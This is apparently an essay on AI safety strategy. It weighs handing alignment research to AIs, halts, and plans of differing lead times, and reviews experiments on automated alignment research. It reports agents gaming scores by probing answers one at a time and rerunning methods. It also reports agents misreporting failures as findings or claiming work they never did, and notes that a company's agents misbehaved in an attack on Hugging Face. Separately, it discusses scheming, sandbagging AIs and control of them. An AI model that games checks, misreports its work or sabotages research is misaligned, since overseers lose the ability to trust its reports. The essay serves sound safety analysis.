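The hardest goal is a method that aligns superintelligence. A developer with such a method could build superintelligence safely and give the method to its rivals. They would probably use it if it took little extra time or money, but if it slowed them down a lot, a rival in a hurry would leave it out and the danger would remain. Nobody has such a method yet. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

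Handoff is a nearer goal because people would have to align only one AI, roughly as capable as the best human experts, which would then work out how to align its more capable successors. Christiano describes a similar hope, that AIs will find the solution while rapidly improving one another. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that most AI companies know a handoff is deeply unpopular but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad is not building superintelligence.

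People could also halt AI development for a long time without solving alignment first. They would need enough evidence of the danger to convince governments that a halt is worthwhile, and a way to tell when it would be safe to resume. Carlsmith distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, and a halt depends much more on the last two than on the first. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, compared four scenarios and preferred the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, their report implies that this scenario depends on the fewest conditions.

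A halt needs the least technical work of the three, but it only postpones solving alignment, which is still necessary before anyone can safely build superintelligence.

### What an AI must be able to do before handoff

Redwood Research expects that after handoff, an AI would have to align its successors and deal with outside threats. It would also have to improve any abilities that are falling behind, gain extra time for safety work, and decide when making AI more capable is worth the risk.

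Much of this work is very hard to check. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can try a strategy for avoiding an AI takeover several times and keep the best result. The AI therefore has to reason well about questions on which it gets little feedback, and people have to judge beforehand whether it will.

Redwood suggests aiming for an AI with the ability and judgement of the best human safety researchers, and with intentions as good as those of a fairly virtuous group of them. Some critics doubt that human-level judgement is enough, because these researchers disagree about a great deal. Redwood answers that the judgement of any of four well-known people, including Kokotajlo and MIRI's Nate Soares, would probably be enough, although the four disagree enormously. Worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it.

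The AI must also be corrigible, meaning it follows the instructions of the people in charge, tells them the truth, doesn't manipulate them, and lets them change its aims or shut it down.

It has to stay that way under strange conditions. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Each copy could do the equivalent of a decade or two of human work while interacting mostly with other copies, and they might persuade one another of beliefs that no test had revealed. Redwood guesses that extending safe work from a month to a decade is a smaller problem than getting an AI to match top experts safely for even a month, which it expects to be most of the difficulty.

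Companies will do part of this work anyway, because customers want AIs that follow instructions and can handle long tasks. But a scheming AI that is waiting for an opportunity looks as good to customers as an honest one, and possibly better, so companies have no commercial reason to get rid of it. Customers also can't easily compare how well AIs reason about questions that take years to settle.

The main source of risk depends on the developer. On the default path, Redwood expects slightly more risk from AIs that lack judgement, skill or good intentions than from schemers. A developer that tries hard and has months to spare can fix many of the ordinary faults, so most of the remaining risk comes from undetected schemers.

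Handoff might also require an AI that learns from as little data as a human expert does. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime and soon become vastly superhuman. Developers would then have almost no time between an AI ready for handoff and one much too powerful to test. Redwood guesses that handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but admits that the possibility that it does makes the idea less attractive.

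### Whether the first AI would improve its successors

The case for handoff relies on self-correction. An AI that sincerely wants to be well aligned will look for its own flaws and try not to pass them on. Redwood uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the range of starting points from which this works.

A simple model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each generation of AIs passes its flaws on to the next, multiplied by a factor k. After n generations, a flaw of size 1 has size

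kⁿ

Ten generations reduce the flaw to about a tenth of its original size if k is 0.8, but increase it to about six times its original size if k is 1.2. The first AI can therefore have fairly serious flaws as long as k is below 1. The worst flaws are those that affect the search for flaws, such as overconfidence or a wish to please, because they raise k.

Redwood is fairly confident that such a basin exists, but not that it is easy to get into. Staying in it also takes effort, because each gain in capability creates new alignment problems. Solving them might take almost no extra work, or ten times as much work as the gain itself. If the AIs get a good start, Redwood guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about one month.

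One critic describes two kinds of AI that could pass every test honestly and still be outside the basin. The first has aims that match human aims in ordinary situations and differ only when it pursues them with great power. The second is misaligned but doesn't know it, because it has never thought its aims through. Neither is scheming at handoff, but the second could discover its real aims during years of reflection, and better reasoning would only help it do so sooner.

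An author of the AI Futures Project's scenario accepts part of this worry. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, the author defended handing most of the remaining problems to AIs but agreed that making them philosophically competent enough "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

### Decades of work in three months

In a scenario from one 2026 argument for early handoff, a responsible company has a rival that is three months from an explosion of automated AI research. To deal with that safely, the company might need breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agents and philosophy that would ordinarily take 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, the AIs would have to do this work 100 to 500 times faster than usual.

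The argument finds the speed in three places. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. A company could replace 1,000 researchers with 100,000 copies of an AI, which would make research perhaps 10 to 20 times faster, since a hundred times as many workers get in one another's way. And AIs can work around the clock, which adds a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, the lower figures give

50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500

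That is three times the speed needed even for 125 years of work. But the total speedup equals the product of the factors only if they are independent and nothing else limits the research. If the estimate of 50 already accounts for AIs not sleeping, multiplying by 3 counts it twice, and the total is 500.

Copies help only when researchers can divide the work. Where each discovery depends on the one before, 100,000 copies are no faster than one. The speed-up is then 50 × 3, or 150, enough to do 25 years of work in two months but not 125 years of work in three months.

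Some work also stays slow whatever the AI can do. People have to approve decisions, training runs take time to finish, and governments take time to answer. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect. If a share s of the work stays at the old speed and the rest goes k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With a k of 1,500 and an s of only 1%, the result is about 94. Put more simply, 1% of 25 years is three months, so that share alone would use up the whole lead.

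The need for experiments also limits how much extra labour can speed up research. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate, multiplying labour alone by 1,500 makes research only about 39 times as fast. The AI copies would also have to run on chips that researchers want for experiments. Redwood expects work on alignment and judgement to depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities research does, so the 39-fold figure may be too pessimistic for that work.

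| Assumption | Speed-up | 25 years of work takes | 125 years of work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors multiply | 1,500 | 6 days | 1 month |
| The 50 already includes longer hours | 500 | 18 days | 3 months |
| Copies don't help | 150 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 1% of the work stays at human speed | 94 | 3.2 months | 16 months |
| Computing power matters as much as labour | 39 | 8 months | 3.2 years |
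| People check the work | 10 | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |

The last row shows why supporters of early handoff want to stop checking. They think verifying this kind of research is about as hard as doing it, so even good supervision methods would allow only a tenfold speed-up. Developers have begun to test a separate question, whether AI can do the research while people still supervise it.

These results are no more reliable than the estimate of 25 to 125 years, which its author admits is not derived from anything. The work might be only ten times what people could do in the available time, in which case they could keep checking it and would have much less reason to hurry the handoff. If it really is closer to 500 times, the plan works only if almost nothing has to wait for people, experiments or computing power.

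### How much time would be enough

Greenblatt arranges the possible efforts from A to E by how much political will there is behind them.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Lead | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries working closely together | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
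| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and perhaps shaky handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Getting safety research out of AIs with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Time accounts for only part of the difference, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have better security, more money for safety and more careful developers. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

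The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is based on Plan A. In it, a treaty delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, does not believe that, even with the help companies expect from AI, researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

Amodei is more hopeful about a short delay. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying the alignment of those models would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models behave badly in ways that researchers can study directly.

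Both could be right about the value of the next two years. As a rough illustration, suppose Greenblatt's two estimates differed only because of time, and each year reduced the remaining risk by the same proportion. To go from 75% to 7% in ten years, the risk would have to fall by about 21% a year. After two years it would be about 47%, which is a large reduction but still far from a very small risk. Getting to 1% would take about 18 years.

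The true curve probably has a different shape. The first months may help most, because a company in a hurry skips precautions that take only weeks, or progress may be slow until someone has a crucial idea. Supporters of Plan A have tried to survey respected researchers about how much each additional year of lead raises the chance of success. The answers would be more useful than any single estimate of the time required.

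MIRI's preferred halt could last much longer, and people who debate it often talk about 30 years. Its advocates generally doubt that there is a period when unaligned AI could safely do the hardest safety research, so they would rather wait until people can do that research themselves, perhaps after enhancing human intelligence. One supporter of Plan A objects that an agreement may not last that long. Such agreements often broke down in war games run by the supporter's group, which is a reason to get as much research as possible from controlled AIs while the agreement holds.

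A defender of the halt replies that the two plans hardly differ at first, because both require countries to gain real control over the pace of AI development, and countries can decide afterwards how much to use AI. This is true of the politics, but a halt that starts before AI can do much safety work gives up the research help that leads Plan A's supporters to think a decade is enough.

### Dividing a six-month lead

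Suppose a company's nearest rival will pass the closing point in six months. The company must divide that time among training its model further, testing and fixing the model before handoff, and whatever the AI must do afterwards.

The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* recommends that a company stop making its model more capable in general once it is just capable enough for handoff, because a stronger model is probably more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. The company may still have to improve particular skills and make the model trustworthy. It should then spend most of its remaining lead on testing and alignment, and leave some of that lead for the AIs.

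An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The model needs two more months of training, which leaves four months. The chance that it is an undetected schemer starts at 40% and halves with every month of testing. If the AIs are given the job of dealing with the rival only at the last moment, they have a 40% chance of failing to do it in time, and each extra month divides that chance by four. With one month, they have a 90% chance of success, in line with Redwood's guess.

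| Months of testing | Months after handoff | Undetected schemer | AIs run out of time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.5% | 40% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The two middle options are almost equally good, and both are far better than using all the time for testing. The best split depends on which risk falls faster, and a real company would have to guess. If AIs can do years of work in days, they need very little time, so the company should test for longer.

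A third month of training would make the result worse if it raised the initial chance of scheming to 50%. The company would then have three months left, and its best split in whole months would be two of testing and one after handoff, for a risk of about 21%. The stronger model might work faster, but Redwood doubts this would help much. If people need several months to make handoff safe, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

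A company could save training time by improving the skills that handoff needs, especially reasoning about questions with no clear test. A smaller model might then be good enough, and smaller models are easier to check. But the same training might also make the AI better at planning deception, or help people who want to use it to seize power. If outsiders published methods for improving such reasoning, rivals could use them too, and the company's lead might shrink.

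The company can hand work over to its AIs in stages. If the AIs do excellent research but make poor strategic decisions, people can keep making those decisions until a later model does better. The AIs can also start some work while testing continues, if mistakes in it would be easy to notice and wouldn't do serious harm.

Other circumstances call for a different split. A company with a longer lead can pause earlier, before its models are ready for handoff. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, slowing down early loses almost none of the lead, because they have less to steal. With ten years available, Redwood would slow progress throughout, keep a good part of the time for the last stage before handoff, and leave some for afterwards. With decades, it might make sense to stop immediately and work on ways to reduce the risk without AI.

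### How delay can force more training

A company that keeps putting off handoff can leave the AIs too little time to finish their work. Suppose the remaining work would take people 25 years, and the AIs can do it 150 times as fast, so they need two months. The company sets aside that much time, but testing takes a month longer than planned. To finish in the month that is left, the AIs would have to work 300 times as fast as people.

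So the company trains a stronger model, which takes two weeks. Only half a month is left, and the AIs would have to work 600 times as fast. Another round of training uses up most of the remaining time. The company also has to test each new model, since the old model's results may not apply, and it has less time for testing than before.

Companies may be especially prone to this because handoff sounds more frightening than building a better model. Redwood worries that they will postpone handoff while continuing to build better models, sometimes in the name of safety. Companies also have a reason not to build AIs with good judgement, because such AIs might tell staff that the company has been reckless.

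Setting a handoff date in advance would prevent endless postponement, but it could also tempt a company to keep training until that date. A firm limit on capability avoids this temptation, as long as the company keeps some of its lead for afterwards. The AIs may also be able to gain time, for example by helping rivals adopt better safety methods.

There is a good argument for waiting even when the calculation above favours an early handoff. Handing power to a schemer in the first month is worse than doing so in the sixth, because in between the rival might run into trouble or governments might reach an agreement. The calculation leaves out those chances, so it makes early handoff look better than it is.

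### If the work is not finished

A company that reaches its deadline with the work unfinished may still prefer to hand off, depending on what would happen otherwise. If a careless rival is about to build a more dangerous AI, Redwood thinks it could make sense for a desperate company to hand off even to AIs that are probably scheming. The company would be taking a gamble with terrible odds on behalf of everyone else.

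The leading company could instead stop making its models more capable and let its rivals overtake it. It would move all its staff and computing power to safety and offer the results to whoever was ahead. Giving up the lead would also show governments and competitors that the company took the danger seriously. But the new leader might ignore the research, particularly if using it meant slowing down. The roadmap expresses doubt that any chief executive would accept this, but says it could look like the obviously right choice in hindsight. It also warns that "our rivals wouldn't use our methods" is a convenient belief for a leading company.

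Human enhancement would avoid the need to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap's preferred form is whole brain emulation, copying a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulated researchers could work at the speed of AIs while keeping human values. But they would also keep human disagreements and blind spots, so the problem of judgement that critics raise about AIs would remain.

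The roadmap estimates, though with great uncertainty, that emulation would take three to five years once fairly powerful AIs were available to help, given an enormous effort that might eventually cost trillions of dollars. Biologically increasing the intelligence of living adults is even more speculative. A company with a six-month lead could not finish either, and even the one to three years of Plan B would probably be too short. To have a realistic chance, developers would need something like the ten years of Plan A, and they would have to start long before they knew whether handoff had failed.

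## Whether AI that may be unaligned can do the alignment research in time

A company with a six-month lead can't wait for emulated or enhanced researchers, so any large gain in research speed has to come from AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes aiming for what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. The MVP could then help with the remaining alignment work. Using it doesn't require handoff, because people can keep supervising it and checking its work.

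### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge has a number to improve, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Other empirical research is more like biology or physics, in that people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But a wrong interpretation usually leads to predictions that another experiment can disprove.

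Conceptual research can't be tested this way, so people can only think about it and argue. It includes theories of what agency is, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and the overall case that a system is safe. People have a fairly weak record of judging work like this, and disagreements in philosophy or politics last much longer than those in physics. Conceptual ideas can become testable, though, as ideas about deceptive AI did once models were capable enough.

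Carlsmith would automate empirical research first, then use a great deal of it to find out how far people can trust AI with conceptual research. Some of this empirical research would improve methods for checking work, such as having two AIs argue for and against a claim before a human judge, or breaking a hard judgement into several easier ones. Automated researchers could try many versions of these methods and see which lead judges to the right answer.

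Other experiments would examine the AI that produced the work. Researchers could study how its behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and look inside the model for signs of deception. They could also build deceptive models to see which detection methods catch them. If an AI is careful and honest wherever people can check, and nothing inside it suggests that it behaves differently elsewhere, people have some reason to trust its conceptual work.

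The difficult step is moving from questions with known answers to questions without them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can't measure whether good performance has carried over to a task if it can't judge performance on that task. They suggest testing checking methods on questions that experts can judge and novices can't, to see whether a method brings the novices to the experts' answers. This would help, but only with questions on which experts are right.

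Empirical research also depends on conceptual work from the start, because someone has to choose what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that this choice is often the hardest part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advances beyond the reach of experiments. If he is wrong, people will have to make those advances themselves or get them from an AI they can't yet trust.

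### Experiments with a score to improve

Agents have done well when researchers gave them a number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap that the student recovered between the teacher's performance and what the student would reach if trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

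Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

But the agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The best method also succeeded on mathematics and coding, while another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gave no improvement beyond noise, though they suspect their own set-up was at fault. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which were correct.

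In its later study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and checked its score. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

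Anthropic compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures that the researchers tackled, the agents overtook the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

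The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The study is good evidence that it helps to make many attempts with little effort, but much weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas.

Anthropic's monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a future model might.

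In one part of the study, a weaker AI tried to align a stronger one, which is close to what plans for the window require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from an automated audit of the same ten failures, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

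### Experiments without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for GPUs.

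The original authors reviewed both results as they would conference submissions and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' own.

The agents lacked judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

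Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The project's leaders also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, and Epoch AI's test, in which models could not match a human training technique, supports the same conclusion.

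*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers far more papers, though mostly in the physical sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to the work of scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. Reviewers found an integrity problem in 114 of them, most often a claim about work the agent had never done or a number that contradicted the agent's own records.

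Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception in their agents' final papers. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. This kind of checking seems to stop fabrication more easily than it stops bad judgement.

Inside the companies, people still make most of the important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent labour a day. But very little of the agents' output was planning, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks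 that would take a person four to eight hours.

Google DeepMind has used agents more as assistants. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe agents that compare versions of a model and quickly show safety researchers how a technique has changed its behaviour. Several of the company's alignment projects have used them. The Decoder reports that DeepMind regards automated alignment research as a supporting tool, while OpenAI regards it as the centre of its strategy.

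### When people cannot judge the work

The researchers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, but nobody will have that advantage when an AI presents a new argument that its much more capable successor is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training an AI to win human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI can also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Because AIs produce so much research, people also have to review it in a hurry.

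Good papers can also together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give a reason to think a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share an assumption without anyone noticing, because they have the same training and habits of thought.

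In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Developers can't rely on finding their mistakes this way, because the first clear sign that a powerful AI is misaligned might be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith replies that companies need to solve much of this problem anyway. A business that wants AI to design products or find cancer treatments also has to tell good work from bad, so a lot of money will go into better ways of checking it. And people only have to judge research at the level of the best human experts, not that of a superintelligence.

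There is some evidence that AI can help judge research. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting their papers. If AIs recognise poor research more reliably than they avoid it, developers could use the reviewer's verdicts to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject everything. A more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Shah and Farquhar report that people check facts better when an AI gives them evidence, but that also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence can make them trust it too much and become less accurate.

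Carlsmith's reply works best for empirical research. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods are inadequate for the final judgement that a system is safe, because those methods break a question into parts without a good way to combine related, uncertain answers.

### When the AI does worse work on purpose

A scheming AI could plant errors in safety research or deliberately underperform at it. Anthropic worries about the second, known as sandbagging. Carlsmith gives several reasons why the plan could still work. The first AIs able to do the research may not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming. Developers might also use AIs that pursue only limited, short-term goals, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming.

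If all this fails, people could still keep possible schemers under control, as Greenblatt suggests, and give them work that is easy to check thoroughly. Tasks with a score are the best candidates. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that people can delegate these tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. Carlsmith calls relying on schemers frightening and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If a company relied on schemers anyway, it would aim to learn enough to rule out scheming in the AIs it used next.

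Successful sabotage does more damage than an honest mistake, because the AI can put its errors where they matter most. But plausible, poor work may be the greater danger overall. It doesn't require a hostile AI, so it can happen even if every measure against scheming works. A monitor that checks an AI's reasoning for deceit won't catch an honest misreading of the evidence. Poor judgement is also common in today's agents, although nobody has shown that they systematically sabotage safety research.

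A persuasive but mistaken safety case is worse than none, because a company that knows it has failed to align its next model can decide not to use it. If the company believes the mistaken case, it will use the model, and may even have it judge the one after that.

### When the skill comes too late

AI could become good at making AI more capable well before it becomes good at alignment. Capabilities research has more measurable goals, and frmsaul notes that companies are building benchmarks to automate more of it. He wants safety researchers to build benchmarks for automating safety research too.

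Experiments on alignment may also take longer. The agents in Anthropic's study could try many ideas because testing each one took about half an hour of training. Anthropic expects some harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If a single trial took two days, each agent would have had time for only one. The company therefore warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

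Part of the reply is that alignment and capabilities research require many of the same skills. Cotton-Barratt thinks the overlap is so large for empirical alignment research that nobody needs to make a special effort to automate it. An AI that can design and run experiments on capabilities can do so on alignment too. But he thinks deliberate effort would probably help with conceptual research, which lacks a clear measure of progress. People could collect examples of good conceptual work to train AI on, or build benchmarks for it.

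Carlsmith adds that an AI able to take over could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, since it would eventually have to solve the problem for itself. So AI will probably have this skill before people lose control of it. But the skill might arrive only a few weeks before then, when the AI may already be much more likely to scheme.

### When companies give the work too little

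Even a capable and honest AI won't finish the research if its developer devotes too few resources to it. Carlsmith offers no answer to this except that companies have to make the effort. AIs tend to be best at tasks developers have worked hard to make them good at. For alignment, that work means building tools and collecting examples in a young field with few experts to learn from.

The experiments suggest that the agents' labour is cheap compared with large experiments. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can easily afford many projects at $18,000 each. But if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce schemers, researchers might have to pretrain many models in different ways to find out how to prevent it, and would need a large share of the company's chips.

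Computing power also doesn't move to safety just because other work slows down. In August OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Increased training of the company's other models offset about 85% of the drop. Outsiders can't easily tell how much computing power any company gives to safety, as METR found at Anthropic.

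### Six months with a human bottleneck

Suppose AI makes experiments and most other research tasks ten times as fast, but 30% of the work needs human judgement and goes no faster. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 10), or about 2.7.

In a six-month window, a company would therefore finish about 16 months' worth of ordinary research, with judgement taking up almost five of the six months. If all the work went ten times faster, the company would finish 60 months' worth.

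The 30% is only an example, but small changes to it matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Overall speed-up | Ordinary research finished in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments go 10 times as fast | 2.7 | 16 months |
| Experiments go 100 times as fast | 3.3 | 20 months |
| Experiments go 10 times as fast and judgement twice as fast | 4.5 | 27 months |
| Experiments go 10 times as fast, but checking the AI's work adds a third to the judgement | 2.1 | 13 months |

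Doubling the speed of judgement helps much more than making experiments another ten times faster. A company could speed up judgement by building better tools for checking research or, if reviewers can divide the work, by training more of them before the window opens. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in AI research.

The same calculation shows how capabilities research could pull ahead of alignment research. If only 10% of capabilities work needs human judgement, it goes about 5.3 times as fast, nearly double the speed of alignment research using the same AI. In six months, capabilities research would advance by 32 months and alignment research by 16.

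If the necessary alignment research would ordinarily take two years, it would take almost nine months at 2.7 times the usual speed, but the company has six. The experiments would take about 1.7 months, leaving people 4.3 months to do 7.2 months of judgement. Unless the company can find more time or more reviewers, it will have to check the work less carefully and will be more likely to miss a convincing mistake.

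## Laws, agreements and defences that must be ready before the window closes

A company could finish its alignment research in time and still be unable to prevent a catastrophe. A careless rival might build a dangerous AI, or someone might use a freely available AI to attack power grids or design a disease. Reducing those risks takes laws, agreements between states and better defences, and the pace of much of that work depends on how fast parliaments can legislate and factories can produce equipment.

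The table compares the main tasks with windows of six months and three years. The verdicts are rough judgements that assume people start serious work now.

| Task | What AI can speed up | What sets the pace | Ready in six months? | Ready in three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside evaluators | Searching company records | Companies' consent, or a law | Yes, if companies agree | Yes |
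| Fixes for critical software | Finding flaws, writing and proving fixes | Review and installation | Partly | Mostly, except on old equipment |
| Detection of new diseases | Analysing samples | Equipment and sampling sites | Where laboratories already exist | In many countries |
| Government power to block a model | Drafting rules and tests | Votes and hiring | Only in an emergency | Probably |
| Verified agreement between the US and China | Designing and testing monitoring devices | Negotiation, factories and installation | At most a crude pause | Possibly |
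| Vaccine against a new disease | Design | Trials and factories | Probably not | Often |

### Outside access and the laws already passed

Outside evaluators can start quickly when a company wants them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks and needed no new law. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also stop their checks, as Anthropic did with one of METR's.

Laws can make access compulsory, but those American states have passed so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report incidents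 within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Illinois will also be the first American state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state enacted the law, SB 315, in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, about a year and a half later, so none will have taken place if the window closes in six months.

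A short reporting deadline also does little good until a company understands what has happened. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face weeks after the first signs that its agents were misbehaving.

### Power to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation and argues that the US now needs binding rules. Under his June proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

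Amodei has since called for the power to block training and internal use as well. That power is harder to exercise, because a regulator has to know about a training run before it finishes.

Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it, and a new agency has to hire testers whom AI companies also want. Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of safety requirements, a company could easily put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter little, and says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own safety policy. Congress could avoid some of the delay by giving an agency the power now and letting it revise the tests.

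*AI 2040* is not much more optimistic about Congress, which passes only a modest transparency law in the scenario, in 2027. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner pursues a deal with China in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expects superintelligence sooner than that. He partly regrets that the scenario has so little domestic regulation before the deal, because he thinks American rules would make a deal more likely. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he also expects such rules to slow China, because Chinese developers build on American progress.

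### What Plan A would require

Under Plan A, the agreement at the centre of *AI 2040*, the US and China would aim to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, make all AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and ensure neither could race ahead with newly built data centres if the deal collapsed.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing power and pause the training of new models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under shared rules, with a limit on capability that rises for everyone at the same time. The countries stop again in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs under tight control to work on alignment.

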